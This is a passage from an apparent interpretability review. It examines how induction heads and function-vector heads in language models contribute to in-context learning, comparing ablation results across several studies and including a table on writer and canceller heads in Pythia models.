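Ablating induction heads had nearly the same effect as ablating task recognition heads, and the two classes shared many more heads than expected by chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mainly by helping the model recognise the labels. They say this agrees with Yin and Steinhardt, whom they describe as observing that induction heads "overlap strongly" with FV heads.

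This description is wrong for class membership, since Yin and Steinhardt found that the induction and FV classes shared at most 15% of their heads in any model. It is reasonable for the scores, which were closely related. A typical FV head ranked well above average for induction without reaching the top 2%.

The studies also measure induction differently. Yin and Steinhardt used repeated random tokens, which contain no task. Yang and colleagues used few-shot prompts and summed each head's attention from the final colon to the example labels. An induction head should attend to these labels because they also follow colons, but so should any head that reads the labels to recognise the task. A high correlation between this score and the task recognition score could therefore come partly from shared attention to labels, without any copying. Repeating the comparison with random tokens would show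 how much of the correlation remains.

### Copying tokens, copying concepts and recalling order

The name "induction head" may cover more than one class. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or other units of meaning. According to Sahin and colleagues' summary, the concept-level heads matter more for inexact copying, such as translation. These concept-level heads are different from the concept vector heads of Opiełka and colleagues, which researchers find by comparing outputs across prompts.

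This distinction helps explain why HAPAX left translation intact. The rule suppresses copying of exact tokens, but an English word and its French translation are usually different tokens, so concept-level copying across languages remains useful during training. Şahin and colleagues found similar concept-level scores in the ordinary and HAPAX models. A stricter version of the rule, which also counted tokens with similar vectors as repeats, lowered average accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9% but raised translation accuracy to 7.9%. Average accuracy may have fallen because this version left out 52.5% of the tokens.

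A head that does both token-level and concept-level copying would belong to both induction classes. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on random tokens, so their negative result applies to token-level induction. Concept-level heads could still contribute to in-context learning, and some of them could also have high FV scores.

The evidence for induction heads is stronger for exact copying in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from four families a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability of every other listed word as the next token and averaged over 5,000 orders so that associations between particular words would cancel out. In five of the models, the clearest peak was at the word that had followed the repeated one in the list. Ablating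 the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced that peak.

Ablating random heads usually left the peak in place or raised it, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B was an exception. In that model, ablating the top 100 induction heads lowered the probability from 0.071 to 0.002, and ablating 100 random heads lowered it to 0.005. An even spread over 500 words would give 0.002, so both ablations removed nearly all of the preference.

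Bajaj and colleagues also tested a few-shot task in which the model had to repeat a list of 14 letters after seeing other lists repeated. They measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with the next one in the list. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this probability was 0.98 in the intact model, 0.28 with 50 induction heads ablated and 0.90 with 50 random heads ablated. The base Llama model, however, did slightly worse with 25 random heads ablated (0.46) than with 25 induction heads ablated (0.54), and the results varied widely between prompts.

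The scores used to choose the heads also need checking, because the average head in the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.34, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the similar Llama 3 8B reached 0.3. Even so, token-level induction could solve the task by itself, so the result fits the possibility that Crosbie and Shutova's large effects and Yin and Steinhardt's small ones come partly from different tasks. Bajaj and colleagues did not exclude FV heads, so overlap with them could still explain some of the damage.

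### Writers and cancellers

The remaining difficulty lies within the class that Yin and Steinhardt credit. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, with each pair labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Some rules compared numbers, such as labelling a pair A if its sum was more than 7. Others depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

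Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and added those with the largest contributions in either direction. Wang then used pairs of prompts that had the same final question but demonstrated different rules. Wang called a head a writer if it accounted for at least 5% of the resulting change in the answer, and a canceller if it pushed at least 5% the other way. Across the six combinations of model and rule type, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified for both types of rule.

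The table shows the effect of zero-ablating these groups on 500 new prompts. The first three result columns give the change, in nats, in the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so negative numbers mean that ablation hurt performance. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Rules and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
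|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, the two groups' effects almost exactly cancel, so a researcher who ablated them as one class would conclude that the heads have no effect. The two groups oppose each other much as name movers and negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. How closely the effects cancel depends on the ablation method. With mean ablation, removing both groups changed the difference by −0.17 nats instead of zero.

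The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the labels are probably unbalanced. If every pair of numbers and every rule is equally likely, always giving the more common label would be right 60.9% of the time for comparison rules and 70.7% for divisibility rules. The intact models did worse than this, so an ablation could raise accuracy just by moving the model towards the more common label. For divisibility rules, mean-ablating both groups raised accuracy to between 64.4% and 67.4%, more than ablating either group alone did, even though the average support for the right label fell. Measuring accuracy separately for prompts with answer A and answer B would show whether the model follows the rules better or just chooses one label more often.

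The log-probability results are more convincing. Ablating cancellers still helped in all six cases, even though mean ablation preserves any constant push that a head gives towards one label. The heads' contributions also depended on what they read from the prompt. For the canceller with the most negative contribution in each case, Wang kept the attention weights fixed and shuffled the values that the head collects from different tokens, which removed 52% to 83% of that contribution.

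Whether a head is a canceller depends on the task. In Pythia 410M, Wang ablated the group of cancellers found with comparison rules while the model was producing antonyms. The logit of the right antonym fell by 1.56, so the group was supporting right answers in this task. When the model was naming capitals, ablating the group raised the right answer's logit, as it had in the original task.

Despite the paper's title, these heads are only candidates for the FV class, because Wang did not use the standard FV score. A head that opposes the right answer on most tasks would not qualify by that score. But the score is an average over tasks, so a head can rank high overall while opposing the right answer on some of them. The antonym result shows that a head's effect can change sign from one task to another.

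Yin and Steinhardt's ablations therefore support the claim that FV heads, taken together, raise few-shot accuracy on the tested tasks. They do not show that every FV head helps. If some heads oppose the right answer, the accuracy lost by ablating the whole class understates what the others contribute. A small loss on one task would also not prove that the class is inactive there.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of its direction, makes the problem worse. When Wang took the top 20 heads in each model by this measure, the lists for comparison rules contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for divisibility rules contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. So the same selection method can produce a class that mostly opposes the right answer on one task and a class that mostly supports it on another.

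It is unknown how far this applies to larger models. Wang's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters and barely manage the tasks, which are synthetic and have only two answers. Yin and Steinhardt, by contrast, found the clearest advantage for FV heads in larger models and on a wider range of tasks. Measuring each standard FV head's effect separately for every task in a larger model would show whether opposition is common there or occurs mainly in models that have not learned the task well.
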